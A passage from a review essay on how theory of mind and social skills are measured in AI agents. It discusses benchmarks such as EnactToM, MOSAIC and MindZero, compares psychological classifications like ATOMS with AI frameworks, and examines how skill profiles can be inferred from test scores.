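The standard tasks don't fit this conclusion well, because both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions. The process for generating the hard tasks was also designed to make acting difficult. The coding agent saw examples of existing tasks, 90% of which earlier models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. The process didn't select for difficult belief questions, and scores on those questions went up. Part of the gap between acting and answering on the hard tasks therefore comes from how the tasks were produced.

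The two percentages also have different baselines. Whether a partner thinks the fridge is open could be guessed, since the question has few plausible answers, while completing a household task by luck is nearly impossible. Riemer and colleagues avoid this problem by converting predictions into the regret they would lead to, which puts both abilities on one scale. The score of zero for succeeding in all three runs adds little to the averages, since a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time would succeed three times in a row on only about 1 task in 3,300 if the runs were independent. The published percentages are consistent with 40 tasks per set, not 150, so differences of a few points mean little.

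Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of them to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven, an agent shared a crucial fact too late, as agent 0 did. In eight, an agent did its physical task but never told the partner who needed to know. In four, agents wasted scarce messages, for instance by writing to someone they could not reach. Other agents asked partners to work in rooms the partners could not enter, or mishandled their private goals.

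The failures involving private goals are the least convincing evidence of poor theory of mind. In one run, the team's goal was to have the fridge open, but agent 1's private goal was to have it closed. Agent 1 announced that it would close the fridge and then did so. Juneja and colleagues treat the announcement as a failure to foresee how the others would respond. But the agent may have foreseen their response and preferred to be honest about its plan, much as some models in the MINDGAMES contest were reluctant to lie.

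### MOSAIC

MOSAIC, the two-box game in *Belief Without Behavior*, adds body language. Over ten rounds, the agent that knows where the reward is can move, turn and change its facial expression. It also answers a question from its partner every third round. At the end, the box that the partner came closest to opens automatically.

The main score is the share of games that end as the researchers expect. Despite the title, it doesn't compare what an agent says about its partner with what it does. The researchers instruct the informed agent either to act on its own preferences or to consider what its partner believes. When the agents cooperate, the partner should find the reward. When they compete, an informed agent that ignores its partner's beliefs should walk to the reward and reveal its location, while one that considers them should steer its partner to the empty box.

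The researchers tested 11 models that process both images and text, none with more than 15 billion parameters, in 200 games each. Telling a model to consider its partner's beliefs did not reliably change its behaviour in the expected direction. Scoring each step separately gave more useful results. When cooperating, one 14-billion-parameter model consistently looked and moved towards the reward, but its partner's choices were almost unrelated to these signals. A single success rate would not have shown that the first agent signalled correctly.

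Only PCM-LLM, a hybrid system with a separate module for reasoning about beliefs, succeeded in every condition, but its apparent deception is ambiguous. When it was supposed to mislead, its gaze still mostly pointed towards the reward, and its partner tended to choose the other box. The partner may therefore have chosen the wrong box because it distrusted a truthful signal rather than because it believed a false one. The researchers suggest that linking beliefs explicitly to actions may be enough for this task, but they did not test people or larger models, and PCM-LLM also differs from the other models in other ways.

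### Planning and memory

An agent may fail any of these tests because it plans badly or loses track of events, even if it understands its partner perfectly. Riemer and colleagues' own experiments show that this objection is serious. They told Llama 3 70B its partner's next move in rock, paper, scissors, so it no longer had to infer anything about the partner, but it still had a regret of 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple learning program. When they stressed maximising reward and removed the table of payoffs from the prompt, its regret fell to 0.10. They conclude that the model had trouble reasoning over a long prompt, so at least part of what they call a lack of functional theory of mind was not a failure to understand other minds.

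Decrypto answers the objection by removing most other demands. This works well for the experiment in which Alice predicts Eve's guess, because the first turn has no history to remember and the correct reasoning is very short. It works less well for full games, which also depend on finding good words.

EnactToM answers with the trial in which all secrets are revealed, which shows that agents can handle the physical work. But revealing the secrets also removes the need to send messages, so the trial can't show whether an agent can fit a message in among its other jobs. Agent 0 might have known that its partners needed the cabinet number and put off sending it. A fairer control would replace agent 2 with a delivery cart that needs the number before it sets off. If agent 0 also failed to send the number to the cart, the problem would be planning.

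Another EnactToM experiment provides some evidence that deciding what to tell whom is difficult in itself. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed their check on the quality of the secrets, some secrets explained how to coordinate, and the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Agents still failed more than half the time, so other difficulties remained.

MOSAIC's separate scores for sending and reading signals help locate a failure, but they don't always show its cause. Three models left the partner equally close to both boxes in more than half of their games. The researchers attribute this to the models not moving the agents at all, which isn't really a failure of social reasoning.

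### Do better scores help people?

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked whether methods that raise scores on question-based tests also make a model more useful. Two of the methods prompt the model to consider the user's perspective or to think ahead, and the other two train it further. The researchers applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B but only three to GPT-4o, because they could not use reinforcement learning with it.

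None of the methods significantly improved results in simulated conversations about maths, physics, moral questions, coding or editing. On the set that included maths and physics, GPT-4o's score rose from 83.2% to 83.4% at best. The methods helped somewhat with emotional support, where GPT-4o's average rating on one benchmark rose from 7.37 to 7.58. Llama's ratings were more mixed, and the version trained by reinforcement learning did significantly worse on safety and ethics in one of the two support benchmarks.

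Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to talk to the models about a personal problem, such as a crisis at work, and rank the models' replies. People ranked the modified models slightly higher on average, but differences this small could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.52$ for GPT-4o and $0.94$ for Llama). This is good evidence that these methods made little difference to users of these two older models. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind in general, because a better grasp of the user's beliefs may not help much with a physics problem that the user has stated clearly.

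The benefits may also be small because training can raise scores on stories without improving the ability the stories are meant to test. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters went from 23.8% to 85.8% on questions with four nested beliefs, although it had trained on at most three. But the smaller models mostly stopped explaining their answers, and one shortened its responses by 88% while its accuracy on another test nearly doubled. Training models on the correct answers alone, without any reasoning, worked about as well. Lu and colleagues suggest that models can solve these tests by using patterns in how the stories are built. In Decrypto, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had trained on similar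 stories did worse than the original in both roles that Lupu and colleagues tested with human games.

### Learning to infer goals from behaviour

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train models on what people do, without telling them what anyone wants. The model watches someone act, lists several possible goals and gives each a probability. Its reward is

$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

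where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to goal $m_i$, $P(a \mid m_i)$ is how likely the observed actions would be if the person had that goal, and $P(m_i)$ is how plausible the goal was beforehand. A planning program or another language model estimates the last two.

Suppose a model sees someone pick up a plate and considers two goals that were equally likely beforehand. The probability of this action is 0.6 if the person is setting the table and 0.2 if they are loading the dishwasher. The reward is highest when the model gives these goals probabilities of 75% and 25%, which match Bayes' rule. The second sum in the formula keeps the model from committing to the more likely goal too early.

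One test of this used a gridworld where a simulated person wants to bring two coloured blocks together and a helper has to work out which ones. With the original Qwen3-VL-8B model inferring the goal, the helper didn't speed up the task. After the model was trained, the helper made the task 24.5% faster. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, which had to respond without extended reasoning, also gave no speedup, because their inferred goal kept changing and so the helper kept changing direction. In simulated households, training raised the speedup with Qwen3-4B from 2.3% to 19.1%. The speedup fell to 10.3% when the model could consider only one goal at a time, and to 5.2% without the second sum.

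Twelve people then did household tasks in the simulation. The helper made them 2.6% faster when it used the original Qwen3-4B, 19.7% faster with the trained version and 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but a study with so few participants could easily miss a moderate difference.

In the household experiments, the language model only supplied the likely goals, and a separate planning program chose the helper's actions. The results therefore don't show that the model would act well on what it infers. They do strengthen the case for literal theory of mind, because accurate and steady predictions were very useful once the planner reliably acted on them. The same arrangement would have helped Llama 2 in rock, paper, scissors, where a one-line program that plays the winning reply to its predictions would have removed nearly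 all of its regret.

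## How the lists of social skills compare

The trained model in MindZero watches someone pick up a plate and infers whether they are setting the table or loading the dishwasher. A psychologist who sorts abilities by mental state would call this inferring an intention, and one who sorts them by age might call it something toddlers begin to do. Other researchers would describe the task, estimating a goal by watching someone, or the situation, in which a helper and another person want the same thing. All these descriptions can be right, but they lead to different lists of skills, and the lists differ on which tests measure the same ability.

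### ATOMS, a list of mental states

The most detailed list sorted by mental state comes from Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*. They wanted to help researchers and clinicians choose a test for children under six. They searched databases and test publishers' catalogues from 1983 to 2019 and found 3,207 records. They kept 830 studies, which contained 220 distinct tests. They grouped most of these tests by what a child has to understand to pass, and called the resulting list of 39 abilities in seven categories Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS.

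| Category | What the child has to understand | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Typical reactions to a situation; atypical reactions; people feeling differently about one event; mixed emotions; hidden emotions; bad feelings after wrongdoing; ways of regulating emotions; a combined test | 23.9% |
| Desires | Different people wanting different things; one person wanting several things; how desires affect emotions and actions; why someone acts against a stated desire | 21.4% |
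| Intentions | What someone was trying to do when an action failed; identical actions with different intentions; what someone will do, given an intention; intentions in ambiguous figures; which intention explains an event | 4.3% |
| Percepts | What someone else sees; how a scene looks from elsewhere, when this takes mental rotation; how seeing affects action; what someone else hears | 11.7% |
| Knowledge | That nobody can pretend to be something they have never heard of; that people who can't see or hear something may not know it; that people may not know what nobody told them; that new things attract more interest than familiar ones | 19.6% |
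| Beliefs | False beliefs about contents; about location; about identity; beliefs about beliefs; how beliefs relate to actions and emotions; false beliefs after a broken sequence; combined tests | 75.5% |
| Non-literal communication | Irony and sarcasm; selfish lies; white lies; falsehoods told by mistake; jokes; social gaffes; combined tests | 3.6% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies used several tests. Three of the 39 entries are combined tests, so the list contains 36 abilities.

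The ATOMS list records what psychologists have tested, and its entries aren't necessarily separate mental abilities. Fourteen of the 39 entries have only one test each. White lies, mistaken falsehoods and jokes have separate entries, for example, but the test that Beaudoin and colleagues cite for each comes from the same set of stories by Francesca Happé, so the number of entries may depend partly on which stories she wrote.

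Beaudoin and colleagues left out tests of imitation, pointing and joint attention, which they treat as precursors of theory of mind, and tests of cooperation and manipulation, which they treat as more complex behaviour that relies on it. These exclusions are reasonable for a clinician who wants to test one ability at a time, but they rule out much of what the SocialAI project tests and nearly everything in Melting Pot.

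### Sorting by age

A list can sort social skills by the age at which children acquire them. *Social Cognition in Children with High-Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorder and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* used the Theory of Mind Inventory, a questionnaire for parents about 42 things their child may understand. Seven items are "early", such as recognising when others are happy. Another 19 are "basic" and suit children who are starting school. One of these is knowing that someone who hasn't looked inside a cereal box full of cookies will expect cereal. The remaining 16 are "advanced" and cover abilities that develop between about five and eight, such as telling a friend's teasing from a bully's mockery.

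The evidence for such an order is that children of different ages pass different tests. In Beaudoin and colleagues' summary, children show some knowledge of others' intentions at 12 to 18 months, usually pass false-belief tests between three and five, and get better at understanding beliefs about beliefs between five and six. But the age depends on the test. Some experiments that measure where infants look suggest that they have some grasp of false beliefs at 15 months, although other researchers have had trouble replicating such results.

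*Development and validation of the newly developed Preschool Theory of Mind Assessment* provides a more formal check on the order, using a Rasch analysis of 205 preschoolers. This method places children and test items on the same scale. A child of ability $\theta$ passes an item of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

so a child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a child one unit above it has a 73% chance. If older children pass the harder items and the data fit the formula, the items form a sequence. They did, but in two groups, one for thoughts and one for feelings, and one item didn't fit.

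There is little reason to expect artificial agents to acquire these skills in the same order as children. The small model that Lu and colleagues trained could handle four nested beliefs, more than is expected of a five-year-old, but that doesn't mean it could follow a pointing finger, as children do at 14 months. Age labels are therefore a poor guide to which tests will be difficult for an agent, though they are still useful for choosing what to test. Kovač and colleagues used them this way when they concentrated on abilities that develop by about nine months.

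### Sorting by task and by situation

A third kind of list groups tasks by what the subject has to do. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* (Schurz and Perner, 2015) checks nine theories of how the brain supports theory of mind against results for six types of task, which an earlier meta-analysis had identified as the most common in brain-imaging studies. Subjects judged false beliefs, read mental states from photographs of eyes, judged people's traits, watched animated shapes interact, predicted sensible actions or played strategic games. The grouping helps because a brain area that responds to one type may not respond to another. In the strategic games, the control condition is usually a game against a computer. Schurz and Perner point out that players may also have to work out the computer's strategy and goals, so subtracting the brain activity in the control condition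 could remove part of the activity under study.

In *Theory of mind and decision science*, Rusch, Steixner-Kumar and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments and computational models of social decisions and arranged them along two dimensions instead of sorting them into types. Interactivity is roughly how far the people in a task affect one another, and uncertainty is how much they have to decide without knowing. They suggest that tasks draw more on theory of mind as both increase, and that people only represent others as agents with their own goals towards the edges of this space. They relate the arrangement to brain-imaging findings and to studies of autistic people and other primates. They argue for the two dimensions but did not derive them from scores.

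A game that the same group studied shows how the dimensions work. In its standard form, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The player can open a door or listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After two growls on the left, the probability that the tiger is there is

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 97\%$$

This game involves uncertainty but no other person. *Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decision-making* compares it with a version that has a second participant, whose strategy and preferences a player can learn. The researchers also examined whether players who predicted the other participant well made better choices, a question Riemer and colleagues later studied in language models. The typology includes both games, so the solo game can almost serve as a control for the interactive one.

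The Sally-Anne task would presumably rank low on both dimensions, since the child sees everything and Sally never reacts to the child. Secret Mafia would rank high on both. TalkItOut is harder to place. Its guides answer questions but follow a script and never adapt to the agent, so people could reasonably disagree about how interactive it is.

A description of the situation covers who is present, whether they want the same things and whether they can talk. In Clean Up, these facts stay the same whether an agent has to clean the river or only say who is free riding, although those are very different tasks. Melting Pot's chart of concepts, which its designers call a rough guide, is partly a list of such situational features. Because designers can identify most of these features from the rules of a game, this way of sorting needs the least evidence about minds and provides none.

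### Sorting the benchmarks

Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, sorted 21 benchmarks for machines by the ATOMS categories. They divided beliefs into beliefs about the world and beliefs about beliefs, and intentions into those behind actions and those behind messages. They found that many benchmarks tested beliefs and intentions, but that the other categories had received too little attention. The gaps included complicated forms of knowledge, desires and perspective taking, as well as emotions in unusual situations.

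In *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) roughly doubled the list two years later. They reviewed 58 papers and found that most work still focused on false beliefs, usually through variants of the Sally-Anne and Smarties tests. Of the 49 papers that tested language models, only five used anything other than text.

Child psychologists and AI researchers are both interested in false belief, but they differ on intentions. Only 4.3% of the child studies tested intentions, making it one of the two least tested categories in ATOMS, while it is one of the two most tested among AI benchmarks. The main reason is probably that these tests are easy to build, since Ma and colleagues count predicting where an agent is going as inferring an intention, and any program with data on the agent's movements can attempt that.

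Some of the empty categories may also have benchmarks that the surveys missed. Ma and colleagues mainly included benchmarks that explicitly target theory of mind or the inference of mental states. They note that language researchers have studied emotion and non-literal communication thoroughly but rarely mention theory of mind as a reason. A test of sarcasm detection could easily be missing from both surveys because its designers never used the term. Their table also has no row for the SocialAI environments or Melting Pot, so it provides little evidence of how well those cover any of the categories.

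Another weakness of the surveys is that they place each benchmark in the table according to what its designers wanted to test. Ma and colleagues list Rabinowitz and colleagues' maze experiments under both belief and intention. But the observer in those experiments could have predicted the agents' moves by learning that agents ignore whatever is far away. If it did, the entry under belief is wrong, and readers could not tell this from the benchmark's description.

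Ma and colleagues also added columns for the situation. These show whether the tested model only perceives its physical and social surroundings or can also act in them, and whether it interacts with other agents that have theory of mind. Only three of the 21 benchmarks had the model perceive, communicate and act to complete a task. These columns are arguably more useful than those for mental states, because they show that a benchmark of written stories can't test whether an agent acts on what it infers.

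### Google DeepMind's broader framework

Some lists include social abilities as one part of general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The researchers drew the list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and call it a starting point.

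Social cognition has three parts:

- **Social perception** is interpreting cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language.
- **Theory of mind** is reasoning about what others believe, want, feel, intend, expect or see.
- **Social skills** are abilities to act according to norms and expectations. They include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion.

The framework puts nearly everything in ATOMS into its second part, and its third part covers much of what ATOMS leaves out. It splits abilities that the SocialAI project groups together across different faculties. For example, it puts learning by watching others under learning. Joint attention has no obvious place, because the attention faculty covers what a system itself focuses on.

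"Deception" in this framework means misleading other people, and none of the entries covers noticing that someone is misleading you. The closest is probably "source judgments", the metacognitive ability to tell where a piece of information came from. An agent in TalkItOut would need this ability to remember which guide named the red door, but it wouldn't help the agent decide whether that guide was honest.

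Burnell and colleagues say the available tests of social cognition have large gaps. The blog post that announced the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), also launched a hackathon to build new evaluations. Someone who builds tests from the framework alone could cover all ten faculties without including an informant who lies.

### Where three skills fit

The next table shows whether and where three skills appear in each scheme. The rows for ages, imaging tasks and interactivity are partly interpretation, because those schemes describe tests or tasks without naming the skills directly.

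| Scheme | Inferring a partner's intention | Handling several partners | Detecting a lying informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | Intentions | No place; beliefs about beliefs come closest | Selfish lies, under non-literal communication |
| Ages in child studies | From 12–18 months | No place | From about four years |
| Brain-imaging task types | Sensible actions; animated shapes | No place | No place; strategic games come closest |
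| Interactivity and uncertainty | Depends on the task | Usually raises interactivity | Usually raises uncertainty |
| Melting Pot | No place, though many worlds may reward it | The number of players in a scenario | Hidden Agenda, where nobody talks |
| SocialAI list of 2021 | Theory of mind | No place | Theory of mind, as judging who is trustworthy |
| Michelson and colleagues' groups | Intent | No place | Deception |
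| Google DeepMind's framework | Theory of mind | No place; cooperation and negotiation come closest | No place |

Inferring an intention is the easiest skill to classify, although the schemes define intention differently. In MindZero, the helper infers that someone wants two blocks together. Under ATOMS, this could count as a desire until the person starts to act and as an intention afterwards, while Google DeepMind's framework doesn't separate the two.

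The category that includes lies often covers different skills in different schemes. ATOMS groups selfish lies with irony and jokes, and Ma and colleagues followed it when they built a gridworld test for each category. In their test of non-literal communication, a language model reads where an agent went and what the agent said, so it can compare the statement with the facts when judging whether the agent is being deceptive. In TalkItOut, the agent has only the statement and must decide whether to rely on it before it can find out whether the statement is true.

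The category is odd because a liar wants listeners to take the words literally. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm expects others to notice that it isn't true, while someone who deliberately names the wrong door hopes they won't. A child or an agent could be good at one and bad at the other. Michelson and colleagues' deception group is mixed in another way, because it includes a task in which the child lies.

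None of the schemes has an entry for deciding which of several informants to trust, although psychologists have studied this in children since at least 2004. The 2021 SocialAI list comes closest, because it includes trustworthiness among the things an agent should infer about others. This makes it hard to tell from the list whether an agent that fails TalkItOut has trouble inferring intentions in general or only bad ones.

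### Whether handling several partners is a skill

Most of the schemes don't include handling several partners, and where one does, it treats this as a property of the game. The simplest explanation is that each additional partner makes other skills harder to use, rather than requiring a separate skill.

The amount of work grows with the number of partners. With $n$ partners, an agent may have to track what each one believes, which gives $n$ sets of beliefs, and what each believes about each of the others, which gives another $n(n-1)$. That makes 2 and 2 with two partners, and 5 and 20 for a Secret Mafia player, who starts the game with five. An agent that can represent one partner's belief about another already has the kind of ability it needs for all 20, but it may run out of memory or time.

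An agent with several partners must also choose whom to reason about. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory-of-mind tasks into two steps. The agent first decides whether and how to reason about a mind, including how many levels of nested belief to consider, and then makes the inference. Lists like ATOMS cover the second step. In TalkItOut, an agent might be able to judge a guide's honesty but still fail because it never considers consulting the wizard. Whether the first step is social is debatable, since non-social tasks, such as finding a leaking pipe, also require choosing what to inspect.

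An experiment could help decide. Suppose an agent has to consult either one informant or three in the right order, and the informants are characters in some rooms and information screens in others. The screens give the same information under the same rules. If $S$ is the success rate with characters and $O$ the success rate with screens, the extra cost of having several characters is

$$D = (S_1 - S_3) - (O_1 - O_3)$$

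Suppose success falls from 95% to 60% with characters. If it falls to 65% with screens, $D$ is five points, and most of the drop comes from memory or planning. If it falls only to 90% with screens, $D$ is 30 points, and most of the drop comes from something about dealing with several characters. As with the misleading signpost, $D$ should be close to zero for an agent that starts without any knowledge, but perhaps not for one built on a language model.

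Remembering which partner knows what is the best candidate for a separate ability. Hare and colleagues tested this by swapping one dominant chimpanzee for another during the delay. A test with a single partner cannot measure it, because the subject has nobody to confuse that partner with. This ability would be a useful addition to ATOMS, probably under knowledge. Showing that the subject does more than match records to individuals would still require a control with several cameras that had recorded different boxes.

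For the rest, it seems better to treat the number of partners as a feature of the situation. Benchmark results can then show how an agent's score changes as partners are added, which is more informative than a tick in a column called "multiple partners".

### How well the classifications hold up

No scheme does well on all four criteria for a good classification. A classification should cover the abilities that matter, and its categories should be separable, so that an agent could be good at one and bad at another. Different people should agree on where a test belongs, and the classification should help people build tests.

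Google DeepMind's framework covers the widest range of skills, but it has only one entry for theory of mind, where ATOMS has dozens. ATOMS has the most detail on mental states, but it includes only what psychologists had tested in young children by 2019. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only the early stages of theory of mind. Rusch and colleagues' dimensions can in principle describe any social decision, including ones that nobody has named, but two equally interactive and uncertain tasks would get the same position even if they required completely different abilities.

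The evidence for separate mental-state categories is weak. In the Rasch analysis of preschoolers, the items fitted two dimensions rather than seven, but the test was designed to measure only those two. Beaudoin and colleagues found that only ten of the 220 measures had a formal analysis of their internal structure. They also had to classify some tests by judgement. In one, a child predicts how Ella the elephant will feel about a drink can when someone has secretly changed its contents. They classified this test under beliefs, though it also requires understanding desires and emotions.

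A more basic problem is that some tests may not require the subject to represent another person's mental state. *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* examined classic tests and concluded that this is true of most of them. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* adopts two criteria from that analysis: the subject must have to represent the content of someone else's mental state, and must have to do so when it conflicts with reality or with another person's view. False-belief tasks and Happé's stories meet both criteria. Reading emotions from photographs of eyes and watching animated shapes do not, because a subject can succeed by recognising and labelling what is on the screen.

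These criteria are stricter than ATOMS and probably too strict for a complete list of social skills, since they would exclude simple gaze following. They are still a good filter for anything presented as a test of beliefs. *Deconstructing and reconstructing theory of mind* goes further and proposes breaking the concept down into basic processes before rebuilding it. That might produce categories that really are separable, but designers can't use them until someone has worked them out.

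Beaudoin and colleagues had several reviewers independently screen the first 15% of records. The reviewers agreed on 89.9% of decisions from titles and abstracts, and on 93.9% from full texts. These figures measure agreement about which studies to include, not about which category a test belongs in.

There seem to be no published figures on how often raters agree on an AI benchmark's category, but there are signs that disagreement could be a problem. Sarıtaş and colleagues changed entries they thought were wrong in Ma and colleagues' table. They also found no detailed explanation of what made a model a "social perceiver" or a "physical interactor", so they wrote their own rules.

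Simple percentages would exaggerate the agreement, because some categories are so common. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each tick "belief" for 80% of benchmarks, they will agree 68% of the time even if they tick at random. An observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of only 0.5, below the 0.70 that Beaudoin and colleagues use as a minimum standard when children's answers are scored. Two people could do this for the benchmarks in both surveys within a few days, and it would show which columns to trust.

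Raters should agree more often on features of the situation than on social skills, since anyone can count the players or check whether they can talk. Agreement on interactivity and uncertainty probably falls in between. Raters would need a rule for cases like TalkItOut, where partners answer but never adapt.

Mental-state categories help test designers find gaps. Ma and colleagues used them to design nine small gridworld tests, with 100 examples of each, plus one that checked whether a model could follow events at all. GPT-4, the strongest model they tried in 2023, got 91% on inferring which subgoal an agent was pursuing, but had trouble with preferences, limited perception, missing knowledge and beliefs about beliefs, so testing only intentions would have made it look much more capable.

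But a category such as "selfish lies", which includes TalkItOut, doesn't help the designer find out why an agent fails. A description of the task is more useful because it shows which features to vary in control conditions. In TalkItOut, the agent is in a room with three partners, one of whom lies, and it must ask questions in a certain order and can't undo a wrong choice. The designer can therefore remove a partner, make the liar honest, let the agent ask in any order or allow a second attempt. These changes can be made one at a time, which the original comparison with and without the liar did not do.

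## Can skill levels be inferred from scores?

Changing TalkItOut one feature at a time requires retraining agents after every change. Inferring skill levels from existing scores would avoid this retraining, and a table of the skills that each test requires could make this possible. If an agent fails every test that requires joint attention and passes the others, weak joint attention is the most likely cause. But this inference only works if the table lists the right skills and the tests require different enough combinations of them to tell the skills apart.

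### The SocialAI skill table

Kovač and colleagues published such a table with their 2021 environments. It lists eight skills and marks each skill an environment requires with one or two plus signs. SocialEnv, which mixes the other environments, has two plus signs for all eight skills, so the table is useful mainly for the other six environments.

| Skill | Environments that require it, out of six |
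|---|---|
| Inferring intent | 6 |
| Handling diverse frames | 6 |
| Combining sight, movement and speech | 5 |
| Imitation | 3 |
| Joint attention | 3 |
| Recognising a teaching frame | 2 |
| False belief | 1 |
| Learning the partner's role | 1 |

Every environment requires agents to infer intentions, so one can't measure how much that skill matters by comparing tests that require it with tests that don't. An agent that can't infer intentions should do badly everywhere, but so should an agent that rarely finds a reward. Every environment also requires agents to handle diverse frames, so an agent that is good at frames and bad at intentions could have the same scores as one with the opposite strengths.

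The number of plus signs helps only a little. TalkItOut has two for inferring intent and Dance has one, but the caption doesn't explain what the second plus adds, and the two environments differ in almost every other way.

A skill that only one environment requires is also hard to isolate. CoinThief is the only one of the six environments marked for false belief and the only one where the agent has to count coins, so a low score could come from a weakness in either skill. Six scores also can't determine eight independent skill levels, however the marks are distributed.

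Kovač and colleagues used the table as an overview and did not try to estimate skill levels from it. Changing a single environment, as they did by removing the liar from TalkItOut, is a better way to isolate a skill, provided the change removes only one demand.

### Two agents with the same scores

A hypothetical example shows the problem. An agent must get through $n$ rooms. To leave each room, it must question characters in the right order and work out which of them means well. If in each room it has a fixed probability $I$ of inferring intentions correctly and a fixed probability $S$ of getting the order right, it gets through all $n$ rooms with probability $(I \cdot S)^n$.

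Agent A is good with intentions ($I = 0.9$) and weaker with the order ($S = 0.6$). Agent B is the reverse.

| Test | Skills required | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room | Both | 54% | 54% |
| Two rooms | Both | 29% | 29% |
| Three rooms | Both | 16% | 16% |
| One room with information screens | Order only | 60% | 90% |

The first three tests differ a lot in difficulty, but their scores depend only on the product of the two skills. That product is 0.54 for both agents, so these tests cannot separate them, and a test with four rooms could not either. The last test replaces the characters with screens that are always right, so the agent only has to consult them in the right order. This skill is 0.6 for agent A and 0.9 for agent B. Dividing the product by it gives the other skill, which is $0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9$ for agent A and $0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6$ for agent B.

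The difference matters for improving the agents, because agent A needs practice with sequences and agent B needs practice with people. Even a benchmark with hundreds of tests can fail to reveal this difference if the harder tests always require more of both skills.

### Working backwards from demands

An agent's ability levels can be estimated by recording how much of each ability a test demands, then finding the levels that best explain the agent's scores. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. That an athlete cleared 85% of their attempts reveals little unless you know how high the bars were. If you know the heights, you can estimate how high the athlete can jump and predict the result at a new height.

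The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a list of abilities.
2. Rate how much of each ability every test demands.
3. Choose a formula that turns abilities and demands into an expected score.
4. Find the ability levels that make the agent's actual scores most plausible.
5. Use them to predict scores on tests that played no part in the estimate.

For a single ability, the formula can be the same as in the Rasch analysis of preschoolers, where the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. A Rasch analysis estimates each item's difficulty from many people's scores, whereas here someone rates the demand by looking at the test. This allows one agent's abilities to be estimated without comparing it to others, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the ratings.

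The result is a capability profile, a set of estimated skill levels for one agent. The methods in the next two sections use Bayesian statistics, so they give a range of plausible values for each skill. A wide range means the tests provide little evidence about that skill.

### The Melting Pot contest

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a contest based on Melting Pot. An entry's score was the average reward its agents earned among unfamiliar partners. Twenty-three teams took part. In the final phase, the organisers tested 26 entries on 51 scenarios they had held back. Most entries played each scenario 80 times, and eight weaker ones played it 20 times.

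The organisers had marked each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands related to cooperation. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so their effects could not be separated. The same was true of teaching and sanctioning. Tešić and colleagues kept one demand from each group, so the ability they call handling time pressure could equally be an ability to choose partners.

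They also dropped the demands that went with higher scores, because a demand should make a task harder. The seven that remained were prosocial behaviour involving newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity. Being a visitor is a feature of the situation, since it means the entry's agents were in the minority. Choosing demands by their relationship to the scores also makes those scores easier for the model to fit.

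The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, by multiplying seven numbers:

$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if demand } j \text{ is present} \\ \rho & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet demand $j$, and $\rho$ is its base chance, which replaces every absent demand. Because the numbers are multiplied, a strong ability can't fully make up for a weak one.

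One of Team 1's entries had an estimated base chance of 0.82, a reciprocity of 0.42 and a visitor ability of 0.98. Its predicted score is about 0.26 in a scenario with none of the seven demands, 0.13 if the only demand is reciprocity, and 0.31 if the only demand is being a visitor. The entry seems to have done better as a visitor, which is odd if being a visitor is supposed to be a demand.

Tešić and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of four alternatives: always predicting the entry's average score, linear regression, and two more flexible methods, XGBoost and TabPFN. The model predicted scores more accurately than the average did for most entries, and was about as accurate as linear regression. XGBoost and TabPFN were slightly more accurate, but they don't produce a profile of abilities.

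For several entries, none of the methods predicted well, perhaps because the demands left out something important. Tešić and colleagues therefore interpreted an entry's profile only if the model explained more than 25% of the variation in its scores. This threshold is low, because up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

The prediction test was also fairly easy. Most entries had 16 averages per scenario, or 816 in total, and 163 of these were set aside for testing. Since 163 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have appeared in both training and testing, and a random split would put nearly all of them in both. The model was therefore mostly predicting new episodes of familiar scenarios. Holding back whole scenarios, or whole worlds such as Clean Up, would better test whether the abilities carry over to new settings.

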